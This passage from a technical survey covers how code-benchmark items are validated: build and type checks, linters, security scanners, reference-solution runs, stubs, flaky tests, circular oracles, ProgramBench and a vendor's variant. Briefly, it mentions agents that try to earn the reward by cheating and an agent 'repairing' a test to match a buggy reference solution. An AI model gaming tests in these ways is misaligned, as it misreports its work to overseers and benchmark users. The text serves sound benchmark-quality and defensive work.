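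Some of DSL-Bench's gap may come from the grading. For behaviour trees and a few other languages, the semantic check compares the structure of an answer with an expected structure, so it could reject a correct answer written in an unusual form. Zhou and colleagues inspected 20 outputs per language to see whether the verdicts made sense, which is enough to notice a badly broken check but not one that occasionally fails a correct answer. They also left out closed frontier models, which would probably have scored higher.

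Jiang, Yap and Liang (2025), in *OSS-Bench*, used large existing programs instead of small tasks. They asked models to improve the safety and efficiency of individual functions from the PHP interpreter (10,534 functions) and the SQLite database engine (7,321). The procedure has three stages:

1. Replace one original function with the model's version, rebuild the whole project and record whether it compiles.
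2. Choose about 100 of the functions that compiled, put them all in at once and run the project's own test suite. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random selections.
3. Count the memory errors, such as reads beyond the end of an array, that special monitoring code reports along the way.

On SQLite, OpenAI's o3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B had almost the same compile rate, 96.7% and 96.3%, but their test pass rates were 91.8% and 72.0%. Compilation therefore revealed little of the difference in how much the two models damaged the program.

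Each test run contains many replacements, and one bad function can stop the whole suite from starting, so the test figures aren't error rates for single functions. The suite also misses faulty functions that it never runs. Jiang and colleagues showed this by feeding 50,000 mutated inputs to each of 500 PHP versions from the second stage. They found 336 distinct memory bugs with o1's functions and 736 with Qwen3-30B's, compared with 56 in the original PHP.

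Mündler and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of compilation. Their method stops a model from generating any token that could not lead to a well-typed program. When models wrote solutions from a description, the method cut compile errors by 75% on one benchmark and 56% on another, but the share of correct programs rose by only 3.5% in relative terms. This was partly because the stronger models made few compile errors to begin with, and most of the incorrect programs compiled even without the method. The programs it did fix were often correct. For Gemma 2 27B, 17 of the 26 programs that needed a second attempt also passed their tests.

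These studies all measure models' answers to tasks, so their rates don't carry over to benchmark items that a pipeline has already vetted. AutoCodeBench's solutions, for example, have all built successfully and passed tests derived from their own output, whereas the programs in these studies were checked with independent tests. The studies do show that a successful build alone is weak evidence that a program is correct.

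### Valid items that fail the check

A build can also fail because the compiler is too old, even when nothing is wrong with the item. In the study by Kharma and colleagues, C programs from a Llama 3 variant often failed because they used `bool` without the header that defined it, or constants such as `true` and `nullptr` that the compiler didn't recognise. The C23 standard made all three part of the language, so some of these programs might build unchanged today.

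Whether code compiles can also depend on the platform. *CodegenBench* includes routines for the Sunway supercomputer, whose processors combine a few managing cores with clusters of 64 worker cores. Correct code for that design may not build on an ordinary server.

Missing context can be the main cause of compile failures. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal and colleagues (2026) classified the causes of compile failures in C functions repaired by three models. About 65% of the failures were not the model's fault. Usually, the function needed other parts of its project that the test setup lacked, or the dataset had stripped off its return type. This share hardly changed between a 350-million-parameter model and a 6.7-billion-parameter one, which is good evidence that the setup caused these failures.

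Type checkers also produce false alarms. Only 34% of the GPT-4 answers to BigCodeBench that Pyright flagged were actually faulty. Even maintained software can fail type checks. *TypyBench* (2025) lists no mypy errors for the code formatter Black but 136 for `supervision`, a popular computer-vision library. *Reflective Unit Test Generation for Precise Type Error Detection* (2025) mentions an advanced Python checker that issued tens of thousands of warnings and identified 34 real type errors. A pipeline that rejects Python code for any reported type error would discard a lot of good code.

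Rejecting valid items shrinks a benchmark and can bias it. Items that use new language features or unusual packages are the most likely to be rejected despite being valid, so the remaining items will favour older features and the standard library. Builders can reduce the problem by fixing the version of every tool and recording why each item failed. They can also first build a program known to be good in the same environment, as Jiang and colleagues do with the original PHP and SQLite. In Python, having someone inspect the type errors makes more sense than rejecting items automatically.

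### How dedupe passes

The `dedupe` item passes every check described here. Its syntax is correct, and all its names are defined. The set contains integers, and `sorted` turns it into a list of integers, which matches the declared return type, `list[int]`. The tests call the function with one list and compare the result with another, which also type-checks.

Java and Rust require Boolean conditions, so neither would compile a literal translation of `if x` for an integer. But a model translating the item would write `x != 0` to make it compile, and the code would still drop the zeros.

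Type checks can confirm that a result has the expected type, but they rarely show that it is correct. The type `list[int]` fits `[1, 3]`, `[3, 1]` and an empty list, and it cannot express that each value should appear once or that zeros should be kept. *PanGu-Coder* (2022) describes an early filter that ran model-written programs and kept those that returned the expected type. It let wrong programs through because wrong answers often have the right type. Languages such as Lean and Dafny can express much more, including that a list has no duplicates, but someone still has to write the specification correctly, and a specification can type-check even if no program could satisfy it.

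## Linting and security scanning

Code that compiles and type-checks can still contain constructs that experienced programmers distrust. A *linter* searches for these, and a *security scanner* searches for constructs that an attacker could exploit. A pipeline can apply both static checks to the reference solution, the tests, and any code that comes with the description.

### How a linter finds a pattern

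A linter first parses the file into a *syntax tree*. Each node represents one construct, such as a function definition, a call or a condition, and its child nodes represent the parts of that construct. A lint rule specifies a kind of node and a criterion for it, and the linter reports every node in the tree that matches both.

Pylint is a widely used linter for Python. Pylint's *dangerous-default-value / W0102*, the documentation page for one of its rules, covers functions with a default argument that the program can modify, such as a list. This version of `dedupe` would trigger the rule:

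```python
def dedupe(items: list[int], seen: list[int] = []) -> list[int]:
    for x in items:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.append(x)
    return seen
```

Python creates the default list once and reuses it in later calls. The call `dedupe([3, 1, 3])` correctly returns `[3, 1]`, but calling `dedupe([0, 0, 2])` next returns `[3, 1, 0, 2]`. The types are correct, and a test suite that calls the function only once would not reveal the bug.

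### Likely bugs and matters of style

Some linting rules report names that the program uses but never defines, or code that can never run because it follows a `return`. Style rules cover things like variable names, line length and missing documentation. Breaking them makes code harder to read but doesn't change what it computes.

*Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) counts 127 Pylint checks for errors, 155 for warnings, 76 for code that needs restructuring, and 55 for conventions. These categories are only a rough guide to what a pipeline should reject. Pylint reports an "error" when it cannot import a package, which may only mean that the package isn't installed where the linter runs. Its "warnings" include both mutable default arguments and unused variables.

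Rejecting items for style violations would discard most of them. In Blyth and colleagues' study, between 84% and 87% of GPT-4o's initial programs broke at least one convention rule. The `dedupe` reference solution breaks two, because neither the file nor the function has a docstring, a short explanation placed at the top. If a model added both docstrings, the solution would pass Pylint but still drop zeros. A builder who wants a uniform style can run an automatic formatter and keep the items.

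### Lint findings and functional correctness

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely lint findings track correctness by comparing programs that passed LiveCodeBench's tests with programs that failed. The study used Pylint and two other tools to analyse 65,663 Python programs written by 73 models. Error, warning and refactoring counts overlapped heavily between the two groups. Convention counts separated the groups best, but program length may explain part of this, since passing programs were longer on average.

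The table gives average Pylint findings per program on the hard tasks for five of the models.

| Model | Warnings, all programs | Warnings, passing programs | Errors, all programs | Errors, passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (High) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
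| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 47.05 | 44.12 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The columns for all programs include the passing ones, which narrows the gaps. Even so, warnings depend far more on which model wrote the code than on whether the code works. For three of the five models, passing programs had slightly more errors on average than the full set.

A limit on the number of findings would also favour easy items. Passing programs by Qwen3-235B-A22B averaged 5.2 findings on easy tasks and 13.9 on hard ones, but only because the hard programs were longer. Per hundred lines of code, they averaged 45.7 findings on easy tasks and 33.8 on hard ones.

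Models that solved more LiveCodeBench tasks tended to produce code with fewer errors but more convention and restructuring findings. When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short functions, the better models usually had fewer findings overall. A threshold that suits one benchmark may therefore be wrong for another.

Blyth and colleagues removed linting and security findings from programs and checked whether correctness improved. GPT-4o wrote programs for 470 security-related prompts. Pylint and the security scanner Bandit checked each program, and the model used the findings to rewrite the code, for up to ten rounds. When it received all findings at once, the share of programs with a convention finding fell from 84% to 12%, and the share with a security finding fell from 45% to 14%. The share that passed their tests rose only from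 38% to 48%. Even that increase may not be due to the linter and scanner, because the model also received error messages from failed tests.

An example from Blyth and colleagues shows how a repair can remove a finding and break the program. A function counts the rows in a database table whose name the caller supplies, and Bandit flags the code because it builds the query from strings. GPT-4o replaced the table name with a placeholder, which is the usual remedy. SQLite, which the example uses, accepts placeholders for values but not for table names, so the new query always fails. Blyth and colleagues count the finding as resolved. Their loop could also keep such a repair, because when the old and new versions both fail the tests, it keeps the one with less severe findings.

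### From patterns to data flow

Bandit works much like a linter. It builds the syntax tree of a Python program and runs a set of security rules on it, as *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains. According to Bandit's documentation, rule *B101* reports any use of `assert`. Python removes `assert` statements in optimised mode, so a program that relies on them for protection loses it.

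Bandit would warn about both `dedupe` tests because they are `assert` statements. OpenStack's *B101*, an older version of Bandit's page on this check, rates the warning as low severity and high confidence. Astral's *assert (S101)* documents the same rule in Ruff, a general Python linter. The warning is harmless here, since `assert` is a normal way to write a Python test. It would matter only if the benchmark ran its tests in optimised mode, where Python would remove both assertions and every submission would pass.

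A pipeline that requires a scan with no findings would therefore reject `dedupe` for the wrong reason, along with every other Python item whose tests use `assert`. Bandit can be set to skip test files, and the scan of `dedupe` then has no findings. Specialised linters for test assertions exist, but no general rule can detect that `[2]` is the wrong answer for `[0, 0, 2]`. Pylint and Bandit don't check code against the description, and `if x` is ordinary Python.

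Rules that match the shape of code are also unreliable for finding real vulnerabilities. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting the name typed into a form straight into a database query. An attacker can type text that changes what the query does. A pattern rule can report every query built by joining strings, but it will also report harmless queries made entirely from fixed strings, and it may miss dangerous ones assembled in an unusual way.

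*Data-flow analysis* instead follows values through the program. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes how CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, turns source code into a database that includes graphs of how data moves, then runs queries on it. In the website example, the analysis starts at a *source*, where outside data enters the program, and follows the data through assignments and function calls. It reports a problem if the data reaches a *sink*, such as the database call, without passing through a step that makes it safe. Semgrep, another scanner, uses rules that resemble code fragments, and some of its rules also track data.

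Taint analysis depends on lists of sources, sinks and sanitizing functions. The scanner misses flaws involving a library's database function if that function isn't listed as a sink, and it raises false alarms if the project's own sanitizing function isn't listed. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* attributes both kinds of error to fixed lists that aren't adapted to the application's purpose.

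The usual rules do not cover some serious defects. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) checked whether payment handlers and similar code would repeat an action, such as a charge, if a request arrived twice. Five models wrote 60 programs for such tasks from the task text alone. Dhuri used nine narrow syntax-tree checks, applying to each program only those relevant to its task, and they produced 32 findings. All 18 findings in a hand-checked sample were real defects. A benchmark builder could write similar rules for a known hazard, though Dhuri notes that code can pass all nine checks and still be wrong.

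### What a clean scan is worth

The builder of a security item needs to know whether the reference solution is secure. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared scanners with human reviewers on 1,080 Python programs by GPT-4o. Each program came from a task designed around one weakness, and the reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the programs.

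| Scanner | Share of vulnerable programs it flagged | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both in agreement | 30% | 76% |

Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, but it often passed different ones. By these figures, about 32% of the programs CodeQL passed and about 30% of those Semgrep passed were vulnerable, compared with 39% of all the programs, so a clean scan reduced the chance of the weakness only modestly. The programs that the reviewers called secure may still have had other weaknesses, because the reviewers looked only for the one that each task targeted.

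In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tried to attack code that had passed security scans. Bandit and Semgrep reported no issues in 654 of 1,355 Python samples. A small OpenAI model suggested weaknesses in those 654 files, and an agent built on the same model tried to trigger them in isolated containers. The agent succeeded in 83 of the files (12.7%).

This proves that code with a clean scan can still be exploitable, but the percentage is a poor guide to ordinary benchmark items because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from one deliberately adversarial dataset. The attacking agent may also have repeated the mistakes of the model that chose its targets. For instance, it confirmed every suspected case of weak random numbers, though confirmation often required little more than showing that the program used an ordinary random-number generator. But the agent never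 attacked files the model hadn't flagged, so it may have missed other vulnerabilities.

### Flaws that belong in the item

Even a correct finding may not be a reason to reject an item. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 98 scenarios based on past vulnerabilities in Alibaba's own software. In its repair tasks, the model receives a function that works but has a deliberate security flaw, and must fix the flaw. A pipeline that discarded all flagged code would discard the flawed functions that these tasks need.

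For such items, a scanner should check the starting code and the reference fix separately. A warning that appears for the starting code and disappears after the fix is mild evidence that the item is sound. If the scanner misses the original flaw, the lack of a warning on the fixed version is not evidence that the flaw is gone.

### Working exploits in place of scans

AutoBaxBuilder, the pipeline for generating web-server tasks, replaces scanning with programs that attack the server. Each *exploit* sends requests to a running solution and checks for a visible effect, such as retrieving a random string that the pipeline hid on the server. The same exploit can test solutions in different programming languages because, apart from some access to files, the database and memory readings, it interacts with them only from outside.

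The pipeline also generates functional tests. GPT-5 writes a task description and a formal specification of the server's interface, and four models, including GPT-5, write solutions. GPT-5 then derives requirements from the specification and writes a test for each. When a solution fails, either the solution or the test may be wrong, so von Arx and colleagues divide the repair into two phases:

1. GPT-5 repairs failing solutions from their code and execution logs without seeing the tests, so that it cannot simply fit a solution to a faulty test.
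2. GPT-5 judges every pairing of test and solution, combines the judgements, and only then decides which to change.

In one task, a server draws a small badge from a label and a colour. The original test accepted only one exact string of image code, although the specification left details such as spacing open. The combined judgement was that the test was too strict, and GPT-5 replaced it with a check of the badge's required properties. If no solution passes all the finished tests, the pipeline discards the task.

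The pipeline then tests whether each exploit can distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. GPT-5 runs the exploit on a solution and judges whether the result is right. If so, GPT-5 creates a contrasting version by fixing or adding the vulnerability, working from a plain-language description without seeing the exploit. The pipeline keeps the exploit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the safe one. The altered solution must still pass the functional tests.

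Von Arx and colleagues tested the method on the 28 scenarios of BaxBench, an earlier benchmark with tests and exploits written by security experts. The generated and expert functional tests produced the same result on 80.9% of model-written solutions. Some of the disagreement arose because two of the expert tests were wrong, including one that confused seconds with milliseconds, and two scenarios had ambiguous specifications.

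The generated exploits flagged more than twice as many solutions as the experts' did, partly because they tried more kinds of attack. But among the 2,227 functionally correct solutions, they missed 164 insecure ones that the experts' exploits caught. In about three quarters of these cases, the pipeline had produced a suitable exploit idea but discarded it during refinement because the exploit did not reliably distinguish secure from insecure solutions. The generated exploits most often missed passwords stored as plain text, which the experts detected by looking in the database.

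One author audited all 71 generated exploits and found one unsound. Three authors and a colleague separately reviewed 12 scenarios. They judged the exploits sound in 97% of ratings but high in coverage in only 71%, and they rarely agreed about coverage. For new scenarios, reviewers judged the specification unambiguous in 79% of ratings, based on only six scenarios with four reviewers each.

At least one reviewer rejected every exploit that exhausted a server's memory, because a busy server legitimately uses more memory and no specification set a limit. Von Arx and colleagues left these attacks out of their main results. Comparing a vulnerable version with a safe one cannot settle such cases, because the same model decides what counts as vulnerable in both.

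Most of the models' output goes into refining tests and exploits. AutoBaxBuilder costs much less than expert labour, but it takes two hours to produce one scenario, and a scanner can check thousands of programs in that time.

### Functionality before security

A server that rejects every request is very hard to attack, so a security test alone would reward useless code. SecCodeBench-V2 therefore runs functional tests first, and only programs that pass go on to the security tests. If a program fails the functional tests, the model receives the error messages and may try again, up to three times by default. AutoBaxBuilder's results show why security tests are also needed. On its new scenarios, Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the functional tests in 83% of cases but passed both functional and security tests in only 36%.

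It likewise makes sense for a pipeline to check that a reference solution works before checking whether it is secure. For repair items, the flawed starting code should pass the functional tests and fail the security tests. Otherwise, a solver could get credit for fixing a flaw that the tests never detected.

Security experts wrote and double-checked the tests in SecCodeBench-V2. Some weaknesses, such as poor encryption choices or passwords written into the code, are hard to expose by running a program, so a panel of language models votes on them. Chen and colleagues state that passing their tests does not prove a program has no vulnerabilities, because an attacker may use inputs or routes the tests do not cover. They describe the results as evidence of security only for the behaviour and kinds of attack the benchmark specifies.

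## Running the reference solution against its own tests

To find out whether an item's parts work together, a pipeline has to run them. The standard execution check has four steps:

1. Build the environment in a clean container, with nothing from the author's own machine. This exposes a broken environment, such as one that lacks a library.
2. Run the reference solution against the tests. Every test must pass, which rules out an outright contradiction between the solution and the tests.
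3. Run a *stub*, an empty or dummy solution, against the same tests. They must reject it, which rules out a suite so vacuous that a solver could pass by doing nothing. (The stub files that give type checkers their type information are unrelated.)
4. Run the reference solution again and compare the results. Any difference reveals a *flaky test*, one whose result changes between runs of the same code.

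The `dedupe` item passes all four steps. A stub that returns an empty list fails both assertions. The reference solution sorts its result, so every run gives the same output.

### Clean containers

A program that works on its author's machine may depend on something the author installed long ago and forgot. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict way to expose such dependencies. Its pipeline built 1,648 training environments in which an agent has to recreate an existing program from its behaviour. For each environment, a coding agent writes two scripts. The download script installs compilers and libraries with network access but without the project's source code. The compile script then builds the project in a new container without network access, so it can't fetch anything the download script omitted.

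In one example, the build failed because the download script had not installed the development files for OpenEXR, an image library. The pipeline returned the error log to the agent, which added the package, and the next attempt succeeded. The pipeline also searches both scripts for code that hides failures, such as `|| true`, which makes the shell treat a failed command as successful.

When a reference solution fails its tests, the item may not be at fault. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran the 113 reference solutions of DeepSWE, a benchmark of repository tasks, a few days after its release. All 113 failed because Kim's machine lacked a Docker plug-in that the grading software needed to start its containers. After Kim installed it, 109 passed, but the other four failed even when Kim ran each one alone. Kim leaves the cause of those failures open. It could have been a broken task, a flaky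 test or a change in the environment since its creation. The audit took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar, so cost is no reason for a benchmark builder to skip this step.

### Stubs, fail-to-pass tests and regression tests

The right stub depends on the item. A stub for a single function can return `None` or an empty list, and one for a command-line program can exit without printing anything. For a repair task in an existing repository, the unmodified code is a natural stub because a solver who did nothing would submit it.

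Running every test on both the unmodified code and the reference solution sorts the tests into four groups.

| Result on unmodified code | Result on reference solution | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | *Fail-to-pass test*: checks the requested change |
| Pass | Pass | *Regression test*: checks that existing behaviour still works |
| Fail | Fail | Unusable until someone finds the cause, such as a missing file or a wrong expected result |
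| Pass | Fail | The reference solution breaks something, or the test enforces behaviour that the task asks to change |

Suppose a repository contains a `dedupe` function that returns its input unchanged, and an item asks for a version that removes duplicates. An assertion that `dedupe([3, 1, 3])` contains no duplicates is a fail-to-pass test, because the old function fails it. An assertion that `dedupe([])` returns `[]` is a regression test, because the old function already passes it. The regression test can't show that a new version removes duplicates, but it catches one that crashes on an empty list.

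A repair item needs at least one fail-to-pass test, or a solver could pass by changing nothing. But failing on the old code doesn't always show that a test is meaningful. If the task is to add a `dedupe` function, a test file that imports it will crash on the old code, so every test in the file counts as fail-to-pass, even `assert True`. Running the tests against a stub that defines `dedupe` but doesn't implement it gives a better comparison.

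When a solver writes a whole program, there is no old code to run the tests against, so some pipelines use a stub instead and discard each test it passes. This is useful if the benchmark gives partial credit for each test, because a program that does nothing would otherwise earn points. But it can also remove good tests. A stub that returns `[]` passes the assertion on the empty list, so the pipeline would discard a reasonable edge case, and the remaining tests might not catch solutions that crash on it.

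### Repeated runs

ProgramGym's pipeline runs each test suite twice on the reference program, in separate working directories so that files left by one run can't affect the other. Each run should also start a new process, because some programs give consistent results only within a single process. For example, a version of `dedupe` for words might return `list(set(words))`, whose order depends on string hashes that Python changes each time it starts.

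A few repeated runs can easily miss a rare failure. If a test passes a correct program with probability *q* on each run, independently, it passes *k* runs in a row with probability *qᵏ*. A test that fails one time in ten passes two runs in a row 81% of the time, and a builder would need 29 runs to bring the chance of seeing no failure below 5%.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) includes an example test that appears to have a rarer fault of this kind. The test checks whether the compression program zstd detects a damaged file. It compresses 4,096 random bytes, sets the middle byte of the compressed file to 255, and requires zstd to report an error. Random data hardly compresses, so the middle byte is close to random. In about one run in 256, it should already be 255, so the overwrite changes nothing and the original zstd fails the test. A test with that failure rate passes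 ten runs in a row 96% of the time.

Such faults matter more in a large suite when a solution must pass every test. ProgramBench has a median of 770 tests per task. If a correct program had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each of 770 tests, it would fail at least one in about 7% of gradings.

Some causes of flakiness are visible in the test code. ProgramGym's test linter rejects tests that refer to the network, the current time, or Python's `random` module without a fixed seed. Rerunning the reference solution can't reveal flakiness that affects only other programs. If a test has a two-second limit and the reference finishes in a tenth of a second, the test will look stable, but a correct solution that takes about two seconds will sometimes fail.

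### How many items survive

*How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks from Natural Language?* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) reports how many items the LintBench benchmark lost at each stage of its construction. In LintBench, a model reads a description of a rule and writes the code that enforces it in Android Lint, the standard linter for Android apps. The reference solutions and tests come from Android's source code.

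| After this stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Collect candidates | 478 |
| Require usable tests | 439 |
| Run the reference solution against its tests | 160 |
| Run an empty stub | 156 |
| Remove items that use an outdated programming interface | 152 |
| Review by people | 117 |

Only 36% of the items with usable tests passed them in LintBench's container, although the code is part of a widely used product. The other 279 depended on internal utilities, shared test files or helper code that the container didn't have. Failing is therefore weak evidence about an item's quality, and discarding the failures biases the benchmark towards rules whose code and tests are self-contained. Keeping the discarded items would require recreating more of Android's build environment.

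The stub removed only four items, but the human reviewers rejected 35 of the 152 that had passed every automatic stage. In 22 of these, the description left out something the tests required. One description referred to outside documentation for Google's Firebase service without stating the naming rules that the tests enforced. In 24, a solver had to implement other rules from the same piece of code to pass. Eleven items had both problems.

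The people who wrote the reference solutions knew the missing requirements, so their solutions passed those tests. Similarly, OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen SWE-bench Verified problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they had information needed to pass the underspecified tests. A solver with only the description lacks that information, and running the reference solution can't reveal that.

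### Two programs and a claim about all programs

Yang, Bao and colleagues write their rule for accepting a test as a formula. Let *r* be the reference program, *s* the stub and *L*(*t*) the set of errors that their linter reports for a test *t*. They keep *t* only if

*t*(*r*) = pass, *t*₁(*r*) = *t*₂(*r*), *t*(*s*) = fail, and *L*(*t*) = ∅,

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are two separate runs. The rule involves only two programs, *r* and *s*. Validity is a claim about all programs: the set *A* that the tests accept must equal the set *C* that satisfy the description. The runs show that *r* belongs to *A* and *s* does not, which leaves the verdict on every other program open.

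A suite can meet these conditions and still be too weak or too strict. The single test `assert dedupe([1, 1])` accepts any non-empty list, so it passes the reference solution and rejects a stub that returns `[]`, but it also passes a function that returns its input unchanged. Another suite may require an accidental detail of the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message, and reject every correct program that differs in that detail.

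The runs also don't show that *r* belongs to *C*, because they don't use the description. Replacing the description of `dedupe` with "Return the list in reverse" wouldn't change the results of any of the four steps.

Failed checks are more informative than passed ones. If the tests accept a stub that doesn't satisfy the description, the item is invalid. If the reference solution fails in a working environment, either it violates the description or the tests reject a correct program. If the solution violates the description, the tests may be sound and the item may need only a better reference solution. The builder therefore has to find the cause before deciding whether to repair or discard the item.

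### The circular oracle

A pass by the reference solution is evidence of its correctness only if the expected results come from an independent source. AutoCodeGen instead records them by running the reference solution. Write *r*(*x*) for the reference solution's output on an input *x*, and let *x*₁, …, *xₙ* be the test inputs. With recorded outputs and exact comparison, the suite accepts a program *p* exactly when

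*p*(*xᵢ*) = *r*(*xᵢ*) for every *i*.

When the expected outputs come from running the reference solution *r*, testing *r* against them only checks that *r*(*xᵢ*) = *r*(*xᵢ*) for each input *xᵢ*. Any program that gives the same output each time passes this check, whether or not it is correct. This is a *circular oracle*, in which the program being tested also produces the expected results. The check can still reveal unstable output or a mistake in copying the results, but it can't reveal a bug in the solution.

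The recorded bugs also become requirements. If the reference solution's output on one test input violates the description, every correct program gives a different output on that input and fails the test. *A* and *C* then have no member in common, so the item is not answerable.

`dedupe` has such a bug because it drops zeros. Once the pipeline records `[2]` as the expected result for `[0, 0, 2]`, the test rejects every program that keeps a zero.

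The bug makes correct programs fail only because a test input triggers it. If `[3, 1, 3]` were the only input, the reference solution would still be wrong about zeros, but a correct program that sorts its result would pass. Adding edge cases normally strengthens a suite, but when the expected outputs come from the reference solution, each new edge case may also trigger a bug and make the wrong output the required answer.

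Someone who worked out the expected result from the description would write `[0, 2]` for this input, assuming ascending order. The reference solution would then fail, revealing the bug. But that finding would be lost if an agent then "repaired" the test by changing the expected result to `[2]`, which would make the oracle circular again. Deleting the test has a similar effect, because only tests that agree with the reference solution remain. A builder should treat every such disagreement as a possible bug in the solution, as AutoBaxBuilder does when it judges test and solution together before changing either.

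Recorded outputs are legitimate when the task is to reproduce a given program. The program then satisfies the description by definition, and the solver has to copy its oddities too. If the `dedupe` item supplied a runnable copy of the function and asked for another that behaves identically, `[2]` would be the right answer for `[0, 0, 2]`. The same applies to translating a program into another language or making it faster without changing its results.

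### ProgramBench

ProgramBench, which researchers from Meta, Stanford and Harvard released in May 2026, is a benchmark of this kind. Its 200 tasks come from open-source projects that range from small terminal tools to the SQLite database engine and the video software FFmpeg. The solver receives the user documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read. It must write source code, in any language, for a program that behaves the same way.

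Coding agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the tasks. For each project, an agent first compiled the original program. An agent then studied the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, ran the program on many inputs, and wrote tests of its visible behaviour, such as the text it prints and the files it creates. While writing, the agent measured which lines of code its tests executed and added tests for the lines they missed. The finished benchmark has 248,853 tests. The agents adapted about a fifth of them from the projects' own test suites.

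The pipeline sends a test back to the agent if the original program fails it or if a linter finds a weak assertion. At the end, it discards any test that a dummy program passes or that the original program doesn't pass consistently over several runs.

The solver works in a fresh container, into which Yang, Lieret and colleagues copy only the finished program, its documentation and the test files that a solver could not easily make. In an early version, an agent compiled the program in the solver's container and then deleted the source code, but it often missed caches and build files that revealed how the program worked.

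The benchmark's designers treat the original program as the complete specification, so tests can check any stable, visible behaviour. They found it too subjective to separate meaningful behaviour from accidents of implementation, since the eighth decimal place may matter in one program but not in another. They consider it fair to test all such behaviour because the solver can run the same command as the test and see the answer.

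Running the reference solution against its own tests makes ProgramBench's tasks well posed, but a solver still has to know which commands to try. A May 2026 forum post, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, reports that the tests for seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, use two subcommands that the solver's documentation doesn't mention, so a solver would have to guess their names. An audit by Yang, Lieret and colleagues found no tests of undocumented subcommands in any of the 200 tasks, but it probably missed this case, since the post names the subcommands and reports that the test-writing agent knew they were undocumented.

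The execution check is meant to exclude tests that the original program fails. A commenter on the post noticed that one task had 79 such tests, about 10% of its total, marked as ignored, and took this as a sign that the benchmark was broken. It is still fair to ask why tests written by observing a program later fail on it. Unstable output and differences between containers are likely causes.

In the initial evaluation, no model passed all the tests for any task. John Yang, one of the benchmark's creators, said in an interview with the data company Snorkel AI that GPT-5.5 had since solved cmatrix, a terminal animation. Its solution was in Python, unlike the original. For that task at least, the tests accept a second program in a different language, something that running the original could not have shown.

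### A linter for weak assertions

ProgramBench's linter has 21 rules for tests that are likely to accept wrong programs. Two of them would flag these tests of a command-line version of `dedupe`:

```python
def test_runs(run):
    result = run(["3", "1", "3"])
    assert result.returncode == 0

def test_output(run):
    result = run(["3", "1", "3"])
    assert result.stdout == "1 3\n" or result.stdout == "3 1\n"
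```

The rule `sole_returncode` flags `test_runs` because its only assertion checks the exit code. Any program that ends without an error would normally pass, whatever it prints. `assertion_disjunction` flags the `or` in `test_output`. The original program prints one particular result, so the test should require that result.

The rule against `or` suits a task about reproducing a program but not every kind of item. The description of `dedupe` doesn't specify the order, so a test that accepts both orders is better than one that accepts only `[1, 3]`. Applying this rule to ordinary items could lead a pipeline's agents to write overly strict tests. ProgramGym's linter, which has 37 rules, treats `or` in an assertion only as a warning.

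Rules about exit codes can also flag useful tests. The zstd test checks only exit codes, a pattern that another ProgramBench rule targets. Apart from rare flakiness, it is a sensible test because the same command must succeed on an intact file and fail on a damaged one.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues found that adding the linter and the feedback from the original and dummy programs cut the average share of a task's tests that the dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. The final filter removed the remaining tests that the dummy program passed. Four frontier models also scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, though their ranking stayed the same. This drop is more interesting than the dummy program's result because it suggests that many of the earlier tests had also accepted faulty programs that did some real work. The experiment doesn't separate the linter's contribution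 from that of the other feedback.

### Coverage against the projects' own tests

Yang, Lieret and colleagues also compared *line coverage*, the share of source lines that run during testing, for the generated suites and the projects' own. Across 100 projects, the generated suites averaged 79.7% and the existing ones 56.8%. But the agents had worked towards high coverage, and many of the existing suites consist of unit tests, which check internal functions instead of the whole program.

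Twelve larger projects had suites that test the whole program, which allows a fairer comparison. Median coverage was 67% for the generated suites and 73% for the projects' own. The generated suites had higher coverage on six projects but trailed by more than ten points on four, including the typesetting program Typst, where the gap was 19 points. This is a good result for a largely automatic process, though coverage measures only whether a line ran, not whether a test would fail if the line were wrong.

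### What a vendor changed

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes 50 new tasks in the ProgramBench format. Vetto is a vendor presenting its own product, so it has an interest in finding fault with the original. After auditing the released ProgramBench tasks, the company concluded that the format needed better controls for duplicate tests, environment quality, opportunities to cheat, and fairness.

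Duplicate tests distort partial credit. If 100 of a task's 770 tests check the same help text, a solver can earn 13% of the credit by copying that text. Duplicates make no difference when a solution must pass every test, but ProgramBench also reports the share of tests passed, and training with Vetto's tasks can use that share as a reward.

Vetto still runs tests on the original program and the dummy, and still checks for flaky tests. Five models then write tests in up to 15 independent attempts per program, and the pipeline merges tests that check the same behaviour. Other agents look for defects such as leaked source code, repair what they can, or try to earn the reward by cheating. People review unclear cases and make the final decision on each task.

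These additions address problems that the standard runs can't detect. A hundred copies of one good test all pass on the original program, fail on the dummy and give the same result every time. The runs also give the same results whether or not the solver's container still holds a copy of the source code.

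## Tests too weak to reject wrong solutions

A stub is easy to reject because it does nothing. The wrong solutions that inflate a benchmark's scores usually do most of the task correctly. The two `dedupe` tests are too weak to reject even this program:

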